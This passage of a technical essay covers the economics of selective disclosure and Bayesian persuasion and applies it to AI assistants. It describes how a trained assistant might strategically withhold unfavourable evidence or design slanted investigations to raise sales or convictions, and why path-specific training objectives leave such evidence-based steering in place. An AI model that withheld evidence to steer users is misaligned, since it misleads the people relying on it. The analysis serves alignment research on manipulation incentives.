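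## Selective disclosure: what a sender can gain by withholding evidence already held

The prosecutor had to choose his investigation before he knew how it would turn out, and then report the result. A seller with a folder of test reports, by contrast, has already read them when he decides which to show a buyer. He can't forge a report, because the buyer can check anything he shows her, but he can withhold reports. Economists call this selective disclosure.

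### Unraveling

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that such a seller may be unable to hide anything. Suppose a product's quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the seller holds a certificate that states it exactly. The buyer knows that he has the certificate and that he wants her estimate of the quality to be as high as possible.

If no seller shows his certificate, the buyer estimates every product's quality at 0.5, so every seller with quality above 0.5 does better by showing his. Once they do, only the lower half stays silent, and her estimate for silent sellers falls to 0.25. Now the sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 would rather show their certificates too, which lowers the estimate to 0.125, and so on. In general, if everyone below some quality t stays silent, her estimate for them is t/2. The seller at t must be indifferent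 between showing and hiding, so t = t/2, which holds only at t = 0.

This process is called unraveling. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) describes full disclosure as the unique outcome when the receiver knows that the sender is informed and wants to prove that quality is high. The buyer needs no power to demand the certificate if she assumes the worst when she doesn't see it.

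The result depends on several assumptions, including that showing the certificate costs the seller nothing. If it costs 0.1, measured in the same units as quality, the seller at the threshold t is indifferent between showing it and staying silent when t − 0.1 = t/2. This gives t = 0.2, so the worst fifth of sellers stay silent.

The buyer also has to know what the sender wants. Suppose the certificates are held by reviewers, half of whom secretly work for the maker and half for a competitor. The two groups balance, so the buyer's estimate after silence is 0.5. The maker's reviewers therefore hide every rating below 0.5, and the competitor's hide every rating above it. Half of all certificates never reach the buyer, even though she reasons perfectly about the missing ones.

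Unraveling also explains why the prosecutor would gain nothing if the law let him keep quiet. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that letting the sender conceal some or all of a result doesn't change the possible outcomes of their model, provided that whatever he does say is verifiable and the receiver knows which signal he chose. A judge who knew about the test would take the prosecutor's silence to mean it had come out "innocent".

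### When there may be no evidence

The buyer can't draw that conclusion if the seller might have nothing to show. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tried to explain why company managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the earnings. In his model, investors can't tell whether the manager has the information.

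Return to the seller, and suppose that he has a certificate only half the time. If he has none, he can't prove it. He stays silent when he has no certificate, and also when he has one that shows a quality below some threshold t. A silent seller without a certificate has an average quality of 0.5, and one who is hiding a certificate has an average quality of t/2. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur, the buyer's estimate after silence is

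(½ × ½ + ½t × t/2) / (½ + ½t) = (1 + t²) / (2(1 + t)).

At the threshold, showing the certificate and hiding it must be equally good, so this estimate equals t. Rearranging gives

t² + 2t − 1 = 0,

which has the solution t = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. The seller shows any certificate above 0.414 and hides any below it.

The buyer's beliefs are still right on average. About 71 percent of the time the seller is silent, and she estimates quality at 0.414. The other 29 percent of the time she sees a certificate, and the certified quality averages 0.707. The weighted average is 0.5, the true average quality. But when the seller is silent, she overrates those hiding a certificate and underrates those without one. Sellers hiding a certificate have an average quality of only 0.207, so her estimate is 0.207 too high. Those without one have an average quality of 0.5, so her estimate is 0.086 too low.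 The second group is enough larger than the first that the two errors cancel exactly.

So sellers with bad certificates gain at the expense of sellers who have none. A seller whose payoff is the buyer's estimate gains nothing in the long run, because his average payoff is 0.5 whatever he does. He gains from withholding on days when he has a bad certificate and loses on days when he has none.

As certificates become more common, the seller can hide less. If he has one with probability p, the same calculation gives t = r/(1 + r), where r = √(1 − p).

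| Chance that the seller has a certificate | Share of certificates he hides |
|---|---|
| 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% |

Even a one percent chance that the seller really has nothing lets him hide one certificate in eleven.

Withholding can also change what the buyer does. Suppose that certificates exist half the time and that she buys whenever she expects a quality of at least 0.4. Her gain from buying is the quality minus 0.4. The seller hides every certificate below 0.4, but her estimate after silence is still just above 0.4, so she buys every time. In 20 of every 100 purchases, he knowingly withholds a certificate that would have made her refuse. Her average gain is 0.10, the same as if no certificates existed. If he had to show every certificate he held, it would be 0.14. Even though she knows his strategy, she can't do better, because refusing whenever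 he is silent would mean refusing many good products.

Dye's result also applies to senders with more than one piece of evidence. Gao describes work by Shin in which senders hold an uncertain amount of good and bad news and withhold all the bad news, an outcome known as a sanitation equilibrium.

Receivers may also fail to ask about something because they think it is impossible. Galperti (2015), in *Hide or Surprise?*, considers a lawyer who wants the largest possible refund for damage to her client's property. The damage could be 0, 1, 2 or 3 (in thousands of dollars, say), but the judge believes it can only be 0 or 2. If an investigation gives the same result for damage of 1 and damage of 2, the judge concludes that the damage is 2 and awards that much. The lawyer can't get a refund of 3 this way, so for the largest losses she does better to surprise him with evidence that his view of the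 case was wrong.

In Galperti's example, the judge would award nothing without an investigation. The lawyer can get an average refund of 1.5 if she never hides a possibility, 1.6 if she always hides the two the judge has ruled out, and almost 1.8 if she combines hiding with surprise. This isn't Dye's model, because she has to commit to her investigation in advance, as the prosecutor does. But it suggests a limit on suspicion in both models. Dye's buyer discounts silence because she can list what the seller might be hiding, whereas this judge doesn't know there is anything to discount.

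### Many facts, of which the receiver sees a few

A seller usually has more facts than the buyer has time to hear. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has a lower projected lifetime cost, counting purchase price and fuel. The chart may be accurate, but the buyer still has to wonder which other charts the salesman could have brought.

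In Milgrom's 1981 paper, a seller holds several pieces of data and may reveal only a fixed number of them. He always reveals the most favourable ones. A rational buyer expects this and can correct for it if she knows how many pieces he had to choose from.

Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating with Anecdotes*, calculate how much the receiver loses when she has to correct for the sender's selection. The sender has n true observations of a quantity θ, each equal to θ plus random noise, and shows her exactly one. Before seeing it, she knows n and his preferences but nothing about θ. Each loses utility with the square of the distance between her action and their own ideal action, and his ideal differs from hers by a fixed amount. The sender might, for example, be a politician who wants more investment than an investor would choose and has to pick one economic statistic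 to quote.

If the sender's choices exaggerate by an amount δ on average, the receiver subtracts δ from whatever he shows her. He can't fool her on average. But he is tempted to go slightly beyond the exaggeration that she expects, because that would move her action towards his ideal. In equilibrium he aims for an observation that lies a distance r above his own best estimate of θ, where

r − δ = the gap between their ideal actions.

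He must therefore keep aiming above what he achieves on average. If he has many observations, he can find one very close to any ordinary target, which makes r and δ nearly equal. The equation can then hold only if his target is so extreme that observations near it are scarce. This is why even a small conflict of interest leads a well-informed sender to quote an extreme case, although he almost certainly has another observation that would have told her θ almost exactly.

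Her loss comes from imprecision. Extreme observations can vary a lot, and subtracting the average exaggeration leaves variation that depends on the noise. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a receiver who sees the highest of several observations with one who sees an observation picked at random. The table gives the typical error (the standard deviation) left after she corrects for the selection, for two kinds of noise, each with a typical error of 1 before selection.

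| Noise | One random observation | Highest of 100 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 1.28 |

With normal noise, cherry-picking helps the receiver. Very large errors are so rare that the highest of 100 observations nearly always lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the truth, and she can subtract that amount. Exponential noise has a fatter upper tail, so the highest observation might be moderately or greatly exaggerated, and she can't tell which. Di Tillio and colleagues give a general condition that separates the two cases, and they prove the comparison for a broad class of decisions.

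Even in the helpful case, she learns less than the sender knows. With normal noise, the average of all 100 observations would have a typical error of only 0.10. The benefit also depends on how the observations are selected. Di Tillio and colleagues find that with normal noise a receiver loses if she sees observations that clear a fixed bar, instead of the highest of a known number.

The same mathematics affects which sender the receiver should listen to. Haghtalab and colleagues compare an expert who has many observations but different preferences with a novice who has few observations but shares her preferences. With normal noise, a sufficiently well-informed expert is the better source however much his preferences differ from hers. With Laplace noise, which has fatter tails, a sufficiently biased expert is worse than a novice with two observations. If both senders know the true θ, the variance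 of her estimate from the expert's most extreme observation stays near 1.64 however many observations he has, while the variance from whichever of the novice's two observations is closer to θ is 0.5.

These receivers know how many observations the sender chose from, but Gao studies receivers who don't. Suppose a good drug cures 80 percent of patients and a bad one cures 50 percent. A company tests a bad drug on 1,000 patients and records 500 cures and 500 failures. If it drops 375 of the failures, the remaining records are all genuine, but they show 500 cures in 625 patients, the result expected from an honest trial of a good drug on that many patients. A regulator who knew that 1,000 patients had enrolled would see that 375 were missing. One who didn't know the size of the trial could only discount the result according to how likely it was that the company had left records out.

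Gao proves that senders in this position do best by imitating the complete dataset a better state would have produced. Senders with a lot of data and a bad product gain, while those with a good product or little data lose because the receiver doubts them even though they disclose everything. The outcome approaches full disclosure as the receiver becomes more certain how much data the sender has.

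A sender who knows something about the receiver can also choose which facts to show her based on what she cares about. This can help her, because a buyer who cares mainly about fuel costs learns more from a chart of fuel use than from one of noise. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, show that both sides can benefit. Their results depend on how much the senders compete, whether receivers are wary of senders who collect personal data, and whether firms can also personalise their prices.

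### Commitment

Unlike the prosecutor, these senders can't commit to a rule. *Bayesian Persuasion* assumes that the sender fixes his rule in advance and can't depart from it. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) states the difference formally. A committed sender picks the rule that is best for him, given that the receiver will respond to it in the way that is best for her. Without commitment, following the rule must also be his best choice after he has seen the evidence, given how she will interpret what he shows her.

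The second requirement can leave him much worse off. In the example of the judge, a prosecutor who could offer only his unsupported word would get no convictions. If the judge knew that he held conclusive proof of guilt or innocence, he would get 30 convictions per 100 defendants. He would get 60 only if he could commit to a test in advance.

Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that the assumption is strong and give several kinds of case where they think it is reasonable:

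- The law may impose it. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and they will disclose unfavourable evidence of their own accord.
- The sender may be unable to avoid learning the facts but able to fix a rule for reporting them. A school can decide to give only coarse grades, and a rating agency can publish its scoring method for hospitals.
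- Organisations often bind themselves by contract or reputation to gather certain information, as university departments do when they review staff for tenure.
- Other people may be able to see the test and check its results. Major medical journals accept a randomised trial only if its organisers registered it before enrolling patients.
- The receiver may watch the test herself, as when a customer tries a limited version of some software.

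They also show that the sender wouldn't want to break one part of the commitment, which is to gather no more information after seeing the result of his best signal.

In the anecdote model, commitment helps the receiver as well. Haghtalab and colleagues show that a committed sender's expected loss is the variance of what he shows her plus the square of the gap between their preferences. She knows his rule and subtracts its average exaggeration, so he cannot change the second term. He can reduce only the variance, which is also her entire loss, so he picks the most informative observation, however much their preferences differ. With many observations and common kinds of noise, that is the one closest to his own best estimate. The judge, however, does better with a prosecutor who cannot commit, because unraveling then forces him to show conclusive proof.

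Sometimes a sender would do better to give up choosing. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026), a proposer selects a policy from a basket and puts it to a responder, who can't always tell whether it would benefit or harm her. When the chance that she can tell is low enough, the proposer does better if the policy is picked at random, because she has less reason to suspect it. He can get the same benefit by committing not to learn what the policies are like.

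Real commitments are only partly binding. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a sender who announces a reporting rule that holds only with some probability. Otherwise, he sees the truth and sends whatever message he likes, and the receiver can't tell whether the rule held.

In their example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible and asks the central bank for a report on the economy. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment of 2 if it thinks the chance of a good economy is at least 3/4, nothing if the chance is below 1/4, and a small investment of 1 in between.

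| Chance that the bank resists pressure | Leader's best report | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Partly informative | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | Fully informative | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 2/3 | Uninformative | 1.00 | 0.25 |

When the bank is fully independent, the leader asks for a report that moves the firm's belief to 3/4 or 1/4. The firm is no better off than with no report, as in the judge's case. When the bank gives in to the leader one time in three, the firm has to discount good news, because the leader sends good news whenever the bank does give in. To keep good news convincing, she has to make the official report completely accurate, so the firm gains even though it trusts the bank less.

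If the bank becomes any weaker, even a completely accurate official report can't make good news convincing enough, and the average investment drops abruptly from 1.33 to 1. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such a drop occurs for some prior and some level of credibility whenever the sender can gain from persuasion. It rarely occurs right at full credibility, so a small doubt about a fully trusted sender usually doesn't cause a sudden loss.

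### Trained assistants and their disclosure rules

An AI assistant resembles a committed sender in one respect. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and they stay the same until the developer changes them. The weights fix the probability of each possible reply, given what the assistant has found and what the user has asked. This is a disclosure rule much like the school's grading policy. If the assistant finds a bad review while searching, training has already determined how likely it is to mention the review, whereas a human salesman can decide each time.

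The assistant is also easier to study than a salesman, because an auditor can give it 1,000 folders whose contents she knows and count how many of the bad reports reach the user. The count applies only to that version of the assistant under those instructions, and only if the assistant treats test folders the same way as real ones.

In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) draws a direct comparison with Bayesian persuasion, arguing that designers commit in advance, through training, to maximising engagement, and that this favours signs of trustworthiness over accuracy. Hila argues that unraveling can also fail, because a company may attract users with fluent, confident answers without supplying evidence they can check. These arguments are theoretical and include no measurements of particular systems.

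But commitment in the economists' sense requires the receiver to see the sender's rule, as well as the rule being fixed. Commitment changes what a sender wants to do because the receiver interprets his messages according to the rule she sees. If the rule became more biased, she would discount his messages more. A user who can't observe an assistant's rule won't react when it changes. Haghtalab and colleagues also distinguish these cases. Their sender shows an extreme observation when the receiver can't observe his rule and the most informative one when she can.

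Training could easily reproduce the first case. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for sales, and users already discount its claims. A slightly more selective version sells more because users haven't adjusted to it yet, so training favours it. Once they adjust, becoming slightly more selective again raises sales further. Each round of training adapts the disclosure rule to how users currently discount claims, as an uncommitted sender would. To reach the committed solution, the developer would have to reward each version for the sales it makes after users have learned how it behaves. This is an inference from the models, and it would fail if users never adjusted, in which case the assistant would gain even more by withholding.

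A user who can't observe the rule may also be wrong about how much the assistant knows. In the certificate example, suppose she thinks the assistant finds a certificate only 10 percent of the time, when it really finds one 90 percent of the time because it searches far more widely than she could. When the assistant stays silent, she estimates a quality of 0.49. The assistant hides every certificate below that, so the true average after silence is only 0.29. Her estimates over all products average 0.61, although the true average is 0.5. She has applied Bayes' rule correctly to a wrong belief about the assistant, so her beliefs are no longer guaranteed to be right on average.

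Experience could correct her even if she never understands the rule. If she buys enough products that the assistant recommended without a certificate, she will find that they average 0.29. However, she learns this only from products she buys, and few people buy enough furnaces to notice a pattern. Users would have to pool their experience, and a new version of the assistant could make their earlier experience misleading.

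*Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) studies receivers who respond to the record of past messages and outcomes instead of to a rule they know. The need to build up a record can lead a sender to reveal more than he would in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. It can also lead him to reveal less, even when he and the receiver want the same thing. One example has four states, each with its own best action, and a safe action that does fairly well in most of them. The receiver takes one of the state-specific actions only after a message she has seen before, so a sender who uses a separate message for every state has to wait for her to learn each message.

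Publishing the rule would help only as far as users believed it. A company that builds a shopping service on someone else's model can add its own instructions, which users usually don't see and which may override the developer's published policy. The user is then in the position of the firm reading the central bank's report. If she thinks the policy holds most of the time, the developer may have to make it stricter than it otherwise would, so that favourable reports still persuade her. If she thinks companies override it often enough, a favourable report won't change what she does, even in conversations where the assistant followed the policy.

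## What a path-specific objective leaves in place when the evidence path is allowed

A developer who wants an assistant to influence people only through evidence could train it on a path-specific objective that keeps the evidence path and cuts the bias path. Suppose she does this perfectly, so that she can tell the evidence in a message from everything else in it and knows what each user's state of mind would have been after the default message. The assistant then gains nothing by flattering or frightening anyone, but it still gains by choosing which evidence people get. It faces the same problem as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor if users know the rule by which it chooses, or as the seller with a folder of test reports if it picks each message after learning the facts. Nobody appears to have published this reduction, but it follows from the definitions in a few lines.

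### What the objective still rewards

The causal influence diagram has nodes for the agent's choice, the evidence, the person's belief, her bias state, her action and the agent's utility. Two routes lead from the choice to the utility:

- choice → evidence → belief → action → utility
- choice → bias state → action → utility

The evidence also depends on the state of the world, which nobody controls. "Belief" here means what she correctly concludes from the evidence, and the bias state is everything else about her that affects what she does.

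Start with an agent that chooses a signal, and a person who knows which signal it chose. Write b̄ for the bias state she would be in after the default choice. The path-specific score of a signal is the utility the agent would get if she saw the evidence it produces while in state b̄:

Σ τ(μ) v(μ, b̄).

Here τ(μ) is the probability that the signal leads her to belief μ, and v(μ, b̄) is the agent's payoff from what she then does. The agent can't change b̄, so v(μ, b̄) is a fixed function of her belief. The agent can choose any τ under which her beliefs average to her prior. This is Kamenica and Gentzkow's problem, and the highest possible score is the concave closure of v(μ, b̄) in μ, evaluated at her prior.

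The diagram needs one more arrow, directly from the choice to the judge's belief, because she has to know how an investigation works before she can interpret its result. The designer must keep this arrow too. Without it, the objective would score every investigation as if the judge believed it was the default one. If the default were fully accurate, an investigation that always returned "guilty" would get the highest possible score. A real judge who knew how it worked would learn nothing from it and acquit everyone, while one who didn't know would convict everyone.

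Now suppose the agent sees the facts before it picks a message, which the lecture slides *Bayesian persuasion models* (2025) call ex-post disclosure. The objective scores each message by what the person would do after receiving it, again in state b̄. Suppose also that the agent replaces the seller in Dye's model, who has a certificate half the time and whose buyer estimates quality at 0.414 when he stays silent. The agent's reward is the buyer's estimate. If the agent holds a certificate for a quality of 0.3, showing it scores 0.3 and silence scores 0.414, so the agent stays silent. It hides the same certificates as the seller would.

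Cutting the bias path makes no difference here, because a buyer who reasons correctly from silence arrives at an estimate of 0.414. The designer could treat silence as uninformative and score it at the buyer's prior estimate of 0.5, but then the agent would hide every certificate below 0.5.

### The judge with a bias path

Adding one assumption to the trial shows how much the cut achieves. Suppose the investigator can open his report with photographs of the victim. They have no bearing on who committed the crime, but they lower the probability of guilt the judge requires to convict from 0.5 to 0.4. This effect is invented for illustration.

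An AI agent designs the investigation and receives a reward of 1 for each conviction. Under an ordinary reward, the agent includes the photographs. A "guilty" result then only has to bring the judge's probability of guilt to 0.4, so she convicts 75 of every 100 defendants, 45 of whom are innocent. She reaches the right verdict in 55 of the 100 cases.

Once the bias path is cut, the objective scores each investigation by what she would do if she hadn't seen the photographs. Bringing her to a belief of 0.4 no longer adds to the score, so the agent returns to the prosecutor's original investigation.

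| Objective or investigation | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Ordinary reward, with photographs | 75 | 45 | 55 |
| Bias path cut | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Fully informative investigation | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The cut spares 15 innocent people and restores the guarantee that a rational receiver does at least as well on average with evidence as without it. The photographs had broken that guarantee, since the judge would have been right 70 times if the agent had told her nothing. Even with the cut, though, she gets none of the benefit of the evidence, just like the judge in the original trial.

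The agent also keeps most of its influence, since it can still get 60 convictions with evidence alone, compared with 75 with both paths. The cut would protect the judge far better if she were nearly certain of innocence at the start. With a prior probability of guilt of 0.01, evidence alone could get at most 2 convictions per 100, however powerful the photographs were.

The guarantee also depends on the judge's default bias state. Suppose newspaper coverage had already lowered her threshold to 0.4 before the agent acted, and the default report wouldn't undo this. The objective holds her bias state at its default, so it scores investigations for a judge with a threshold of 0.4. The agent designs one that can raise her belief in the defendant's guilt to exactly 0.4, and the result is again 75 convictions and 55 correct verdicts. The agent therefore still benefits from choosing evidence that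 suits a bias she already has, even though it has no reason to create one.

The designer could avoid this by holding the bias state at an ideal value, where the judge's threshold is 0.5, instead of at the value the default would leave. The agent would then choose an investigation in which a "guilty" result raises the judge's probability of guilt to 0.5. Her real threshold is lower, so she would still convict after that result, but only 60 times, and 70 of her verdicts would be right. This requires the designer to know what an unbiased judge's threshold would be.

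That isn't always obvious. A threshold of 0.4 is right for a judge who thinks a wrongful acquittal is one and a half times as bad as a wrongful conviction. The photographs may have overridden her judgement, or they may have made her appreciate what is at stake when a guilty person goes free, and her verdicts would be the same either way. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes this point about people whom an AI system has influenced by propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. Everything such a person does can be explained by saying that she is rationally pursuing new goals the system gave her, or by saying that her goals are unchanged and the system has overridden them.

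Whether the photographs harmed the judge depends on whether we use her original values or her new ones. She makes 30 errors with no evidence, all wrongful acquittals, and 45 with the photographs and the ordinary reward, all wrongful convictions. Her original values treat the two errors alike, so by those values the photographs leave her worse off. Her new values count each wrongful acquittal one and a half times, so the 30 acquittals also come to 45, and she is exactly as well off with the photographs as without evidence. A designer who draws the bias path has already chosen to judge the outcome by her original values.

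### Why cutting a path doesn't remove the steering

The judge's threshold comes from her payoffs, which the sender in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model can't change. A designer who cuts the bias path removes the agent's reason to change those payoffs. This enforces one of the model's assumptions, and the model's results about what a sender can gain apply to the resulting agent.

Each arrow in a causal diagram represents how one variable responds to others. In the trial, nothing is wrong with any arrow on the evidence path. The test result depends on guilt with known probabilities, the judge updates her belief on the result by Bayes' rule, and she gives the best verdict given her belief. The same is true of a fully informative investigation, which has the same diagram. The two differ only in the agent's choice, which the diagram leaves open because training is supposed to determine it. The prosecutor's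 investigation is slanted because he chose it, out of all possible investigations, to produce the most convictions, and labels on the arrows don't show this.

Everitt and colleagues' graphical test gives the same answer. A directed path still runs from the choice through the belief to the utility, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the judge's belief. The definition confirms that the incentive exists in this example. The agent's best investigation earns 0.6. If only the judge's belief were changed to what it would have been with no investigation, she would believe in guilt with probability 0.3 and acquit, and the agent would earn 0. The two numbers differ, so the agent has an incentive to control her belief. Making the same change to her bias state has no effect, because the score already uses the default state, so the agent has no incentive to control that state.

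A designer could also remove the incentive to influence belief by cutting the arrow from the choice to the evidence. But every investigation would then score the same, so the agent would have no reason to investigate anything, like the signaller in Sahbane and colleagues' second game. A path-specific objective can only keep or cut the whole arrow, so it can't reward the agent for good evidence without also rewarding it for slanted evidence.

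Written norms can have the same gap. Besides its rule against manipulation, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* has a value called epistemic autonomy, which prohibits undisclosed nudging toward a conclusion. A literal reading would allow the prosecutor's conduct, because he uses only evidence and the judge knows exactly what he is trying to do. Unlike a path-specific objective, the specification also favours presenting counterevidence and several points of view, so someone who applied it in spirit might object to his investigation.

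### How much a receiver can gain when she has many questions

The judge asks one question and gets no benefit from the answer. A real user may ask an assistant about many things, and the answers may be connected. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) ask how much such a user could gain from an AI sender that uses only evidence. Their model has no bias path, so it describes what remains when a path-specific objective removes that path completely.

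The state of the world is a string of n bits. The sender sees the whole string and has committed to a rule for what it will tell the receiver, who knows the rule. The receiver guesses every bit and gets one point for each correct guess. The sender gets one point for each bit she guesses to be 1, whether or not the guess is correct. The trial is the case with one bit, where 1 means guilty and 0 means innocent.

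Write R₀ for the number of bits she would expect to get right with no evidence. Yachbes and Tardos prove that if the sender uses a rule that is best for itself, she can expect to get at most

(n + R₀) / 2

bits right. She would make n − R₀ mistakes by herself, so the sender's evidence removes at most half of them. Full information would remove them all. Since she can always get at least half the bits right by guessing from her prior, it also follows that the evidence can't raise her score by a factor of more than 3/2.

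The proof starts with a single bit, adding the receiver's point for a correct guess to the sender's point for a guess of 1. If the true bit is 0, the total is always 1, because the receiver either guesses correctly or guesses 1. If the true bit is 1, the total is 2 when she guesses 1 and 0 when she guesses 0. Over all n bits, the two expected scores therefore add up to at most n plus the expected number of true 1s, so the upper limit on the receiver's score falls as the sender's score rises.

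The other step shows that the sender can always get a fairly high score. It can draw a second string at random from the prior and tell her that the truth is one of the two strings, without saying which. She then considers them equally likely, so wherever either string has a 1, she thinks the chance of a 1 is at least a half and is willing to guess 1. The sender's best rule must score at least as high as this one, and combining that with the limit on the total gives the bound.

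The bound is an upper limit on her gain, and she may gain nothing. Yachbes and Tardos prove that if the bits are independent, she gets exactly as many right as with no evidence, however many bits there are. This is because the sender can run a separate copy of the prosecutor's investigation for each bit. With ten unrelated defendants, each guilty with probability 0.3, she would expect 7 correct verdicts by acquitting them all, and she would still expect 7 with the sender's evidence.

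She can gain when the bits are correlated, because evidence that persuades her about one bit may reveal another. In an example with six bits, only six of the 64 possible strings can occur. She expects to get 3.1 bits right with no evidence and 3.9 with the sender's best rule, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. One of the sender's messages narrows the truth to 100101 or 100110. She then knows the first four bits, including two 0s that the sender would rather hide, and she guesses 1 for the last two and gets one of them right. The sender would score 5.8 if it could treat each bit separately. The correlations reduce its score to 5, and in this example that loss of 0.8 equals her gain.

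A little correlation between the bits doesn't help her much. Suppose the probability of every string is at least 1 − η times what it would be if the bits were independent and each kept the same probability of being 1. She then gains at most ηn bits. With η = 0.1 and six bits, the limit is 0.6 of a bit.

Nobody yet knows the largest possible ratio, which lies between 39/31 and 3/2. The results also assume a sender that always wants the same answer. An assistant whose goals partly match the user's might reveal much more, as the lobbyist does when he cares enough about the facts. But a reward for sales or clicks is close to the case Yachbes and Tardos study, since the developer's system earns it whether or not the answer was right.

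### When one message carries both evidence and framing

So far the developer has been able to compute every score. In practice, she has to estimate what a user would do if the user had the evidence from one message but the mood that another would have produced. She can use Bayes' rule to work out what the user ought to conclude from the evidence, but not how the user would act on that conclusion in a different mood.

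Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, work out when experiments can answer this kind of question. They assume that the experimenter knows the causal graph and the results of every experiment she could run on its variables. She needs to look for a variable, other than the one she is manipulating, that the manipulation reaches along a kept path and from which one kept path and one cut path both lead to the outcome. Avin and colleagues call this variable a recanting witness, because it has to behave along one path as if the agent had acted and along the other as if the agent had taken the default action.

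Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. A researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics only as often as they would have without AZT. This question can't be answered because pneumonia is a recanting witness, meaning that it has to affect survival as if the patient had taken AZT and affect her use of antibiotics as if she hadn't. AZT also causes headaches, which doctors treat with painkillers. The same question about painkillers can be answered because, in their graph, headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so headaches don't have to meet both conditions at once.

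Avin and colleagues prove that experiments can't determine the path-specific effect if the graph contains a recanting witness, but can if it contains none and no hidden factor influences two of the variables. Farquhar and colleagues cite this theorem but state it backwards, writing that the effect is not identifiable if and only if there is *no* recanting witness. The slip doesn't affect their conclusion. They point out a recanting witness in their own diagram, and by the correct theorem this means experiments can't identify their objective over several time steps. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the criterion correctly.

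Whether an assistant's diagram contains a recanting witness depends on how much detail the designer includes. If the assistant's choice is the message itself, and separate arrows run from the message to the user's conclusions and to her biases, there is no recanting witness, because a split at the choice doesn't count. But the user has to read the message before it can affect her. If the diagram includes a node for how she reads it, both paths run through that node and separate after it, so her reading is a recanting witness. If the assistant first chooses a plan or an investigation and then produces a message, the message is also a recanting witness.

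A small example, adapted from one in Avin and colleagues' proof, shows why experiments can't help. Suppose a user who reads closely both follows the evidence and comes to feel at ease with the seller, while a user who skims does neither. A user buys only if she does both. There are three equally common kinds of user, and the developer doesn't know which of two possible worlds is the actual one.

| Kind of user | World A, default message | World A, new message | World B, default message | World B, new message |
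|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skims | Reads closely | Reads closely | Reads closely |
| 2 | Reads closely | Skims | Reads closely | Skims |
| 3 | Reads closely | Skims | Skims | Skims |

In both worlds, two users in three read the default message closely and one in three reads the new message closely, so a randomised trial gives the same result in either world, however many people take part. But the objective counts a sale only if the user would follow the evidence in the new message and would have felt at ease after the default one. Only users who would read both messages closely meet these conditions. The new message scores 0 in world A, which has no such users, and 1/3 in world B, where one user in three is like this. To find out which world she is in, the developer would have to watch the same person read each message without having seen the other.

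Evidence can also cause the feelings that the designer wants to exclude. Suppose a garage's assistant truthfully tells a customer that her brakes are about to fail. The wording may frighten her, and so may the fact. If the designer keeps the effect of the customer's conclusion on her decision but cuts its effect on her fear, the conclusion becomes a recanting witness. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) analyses a graph of this shape. Under standard assumptions, we can estimate from data how much the wording influences her through fear, and the total effect of her conclusion. But we can't separate how much of that total comes from understanding the danger and how much from being afraid of it without stronger assumptions.

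There are several ways around the problem, and each has a drawback. The most practical is to build messages from parts that the developer can vary separately, such as a panel of test data and the text around it. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) shows that a path-specific effect is identifiable exactly when the matching intervention is identifiable in an expanded graph, where the designer can set the cause to different values for different arrows. In the simplest case, the developer can show users the new data with the default text and count how many buy. In the countdown clock example, this means showing the test result without the clock. The method works only if the data affect the user's decision purely as evidence and the text affects it purely as framing. The news about the brakes doesn't meet this condition.

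A developer can also make assumptions that experiments can't check. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) describes a standard set, including the assumption that certain variables are independent across counterfactual worlds. In the example of the three kinds of user, this would mean assuming that how someone reads the new message is independent of how she would have read the default. The score would then be 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9, which is wrong in both worlds. Farquhar and colleagues note that designers can make such assumptions in simulated environments, where they know how the simulation works; nobody has that knowledge of a user.

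*Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) defines path-specific effects differently, so that they are identifiable even when there is a recanting witness. But the new definition measures a different quantity, so a designer who used it would need a new proof that it removes the incentive to influence the user's biases.

Avin and colleagues mention one exception in linear models, where path-specific effects can be identifiable despite a recanting witness. This helps little with persuasion, since a decision to buy or to convict jumps from one action to another rather than changing linearly with belief.

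Farquhar and colleagues can tolerate poor estimates of the default state, because even a wrong estimate removes the incentive if it doesn't depend on what the agent does. The same is true of the bias state when the designer divides the person's mind into a bias state and her conclusions. But her conclusions have to depend on the agent's message, or the agent would have no reason to inform her, so any error in estimating them can depend on the message too.

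A developer would probably estimate them with a model trained on real users' responses, which framing affects. Suppose the model misclassifies a third of the countdown clock's effect as evidence. The clock alone raises acceptance from 0.30 to 0.60, so the objective would include 0.10 of that increase. A test result with a clock would then score about 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the test result alone, and the assistant would again have a reason to add the clock.

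The same error would harm the judge. If the objective treated half of the photographs' effect as legitimate, the agent would include them and design its investigation for a threshold of 0.45. She would convict about 67 of every 100 defendants, and about 63 of the 100 verdicts would be right, fewer than if she had seen no evidence.

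## Receivers who do not allow for selection

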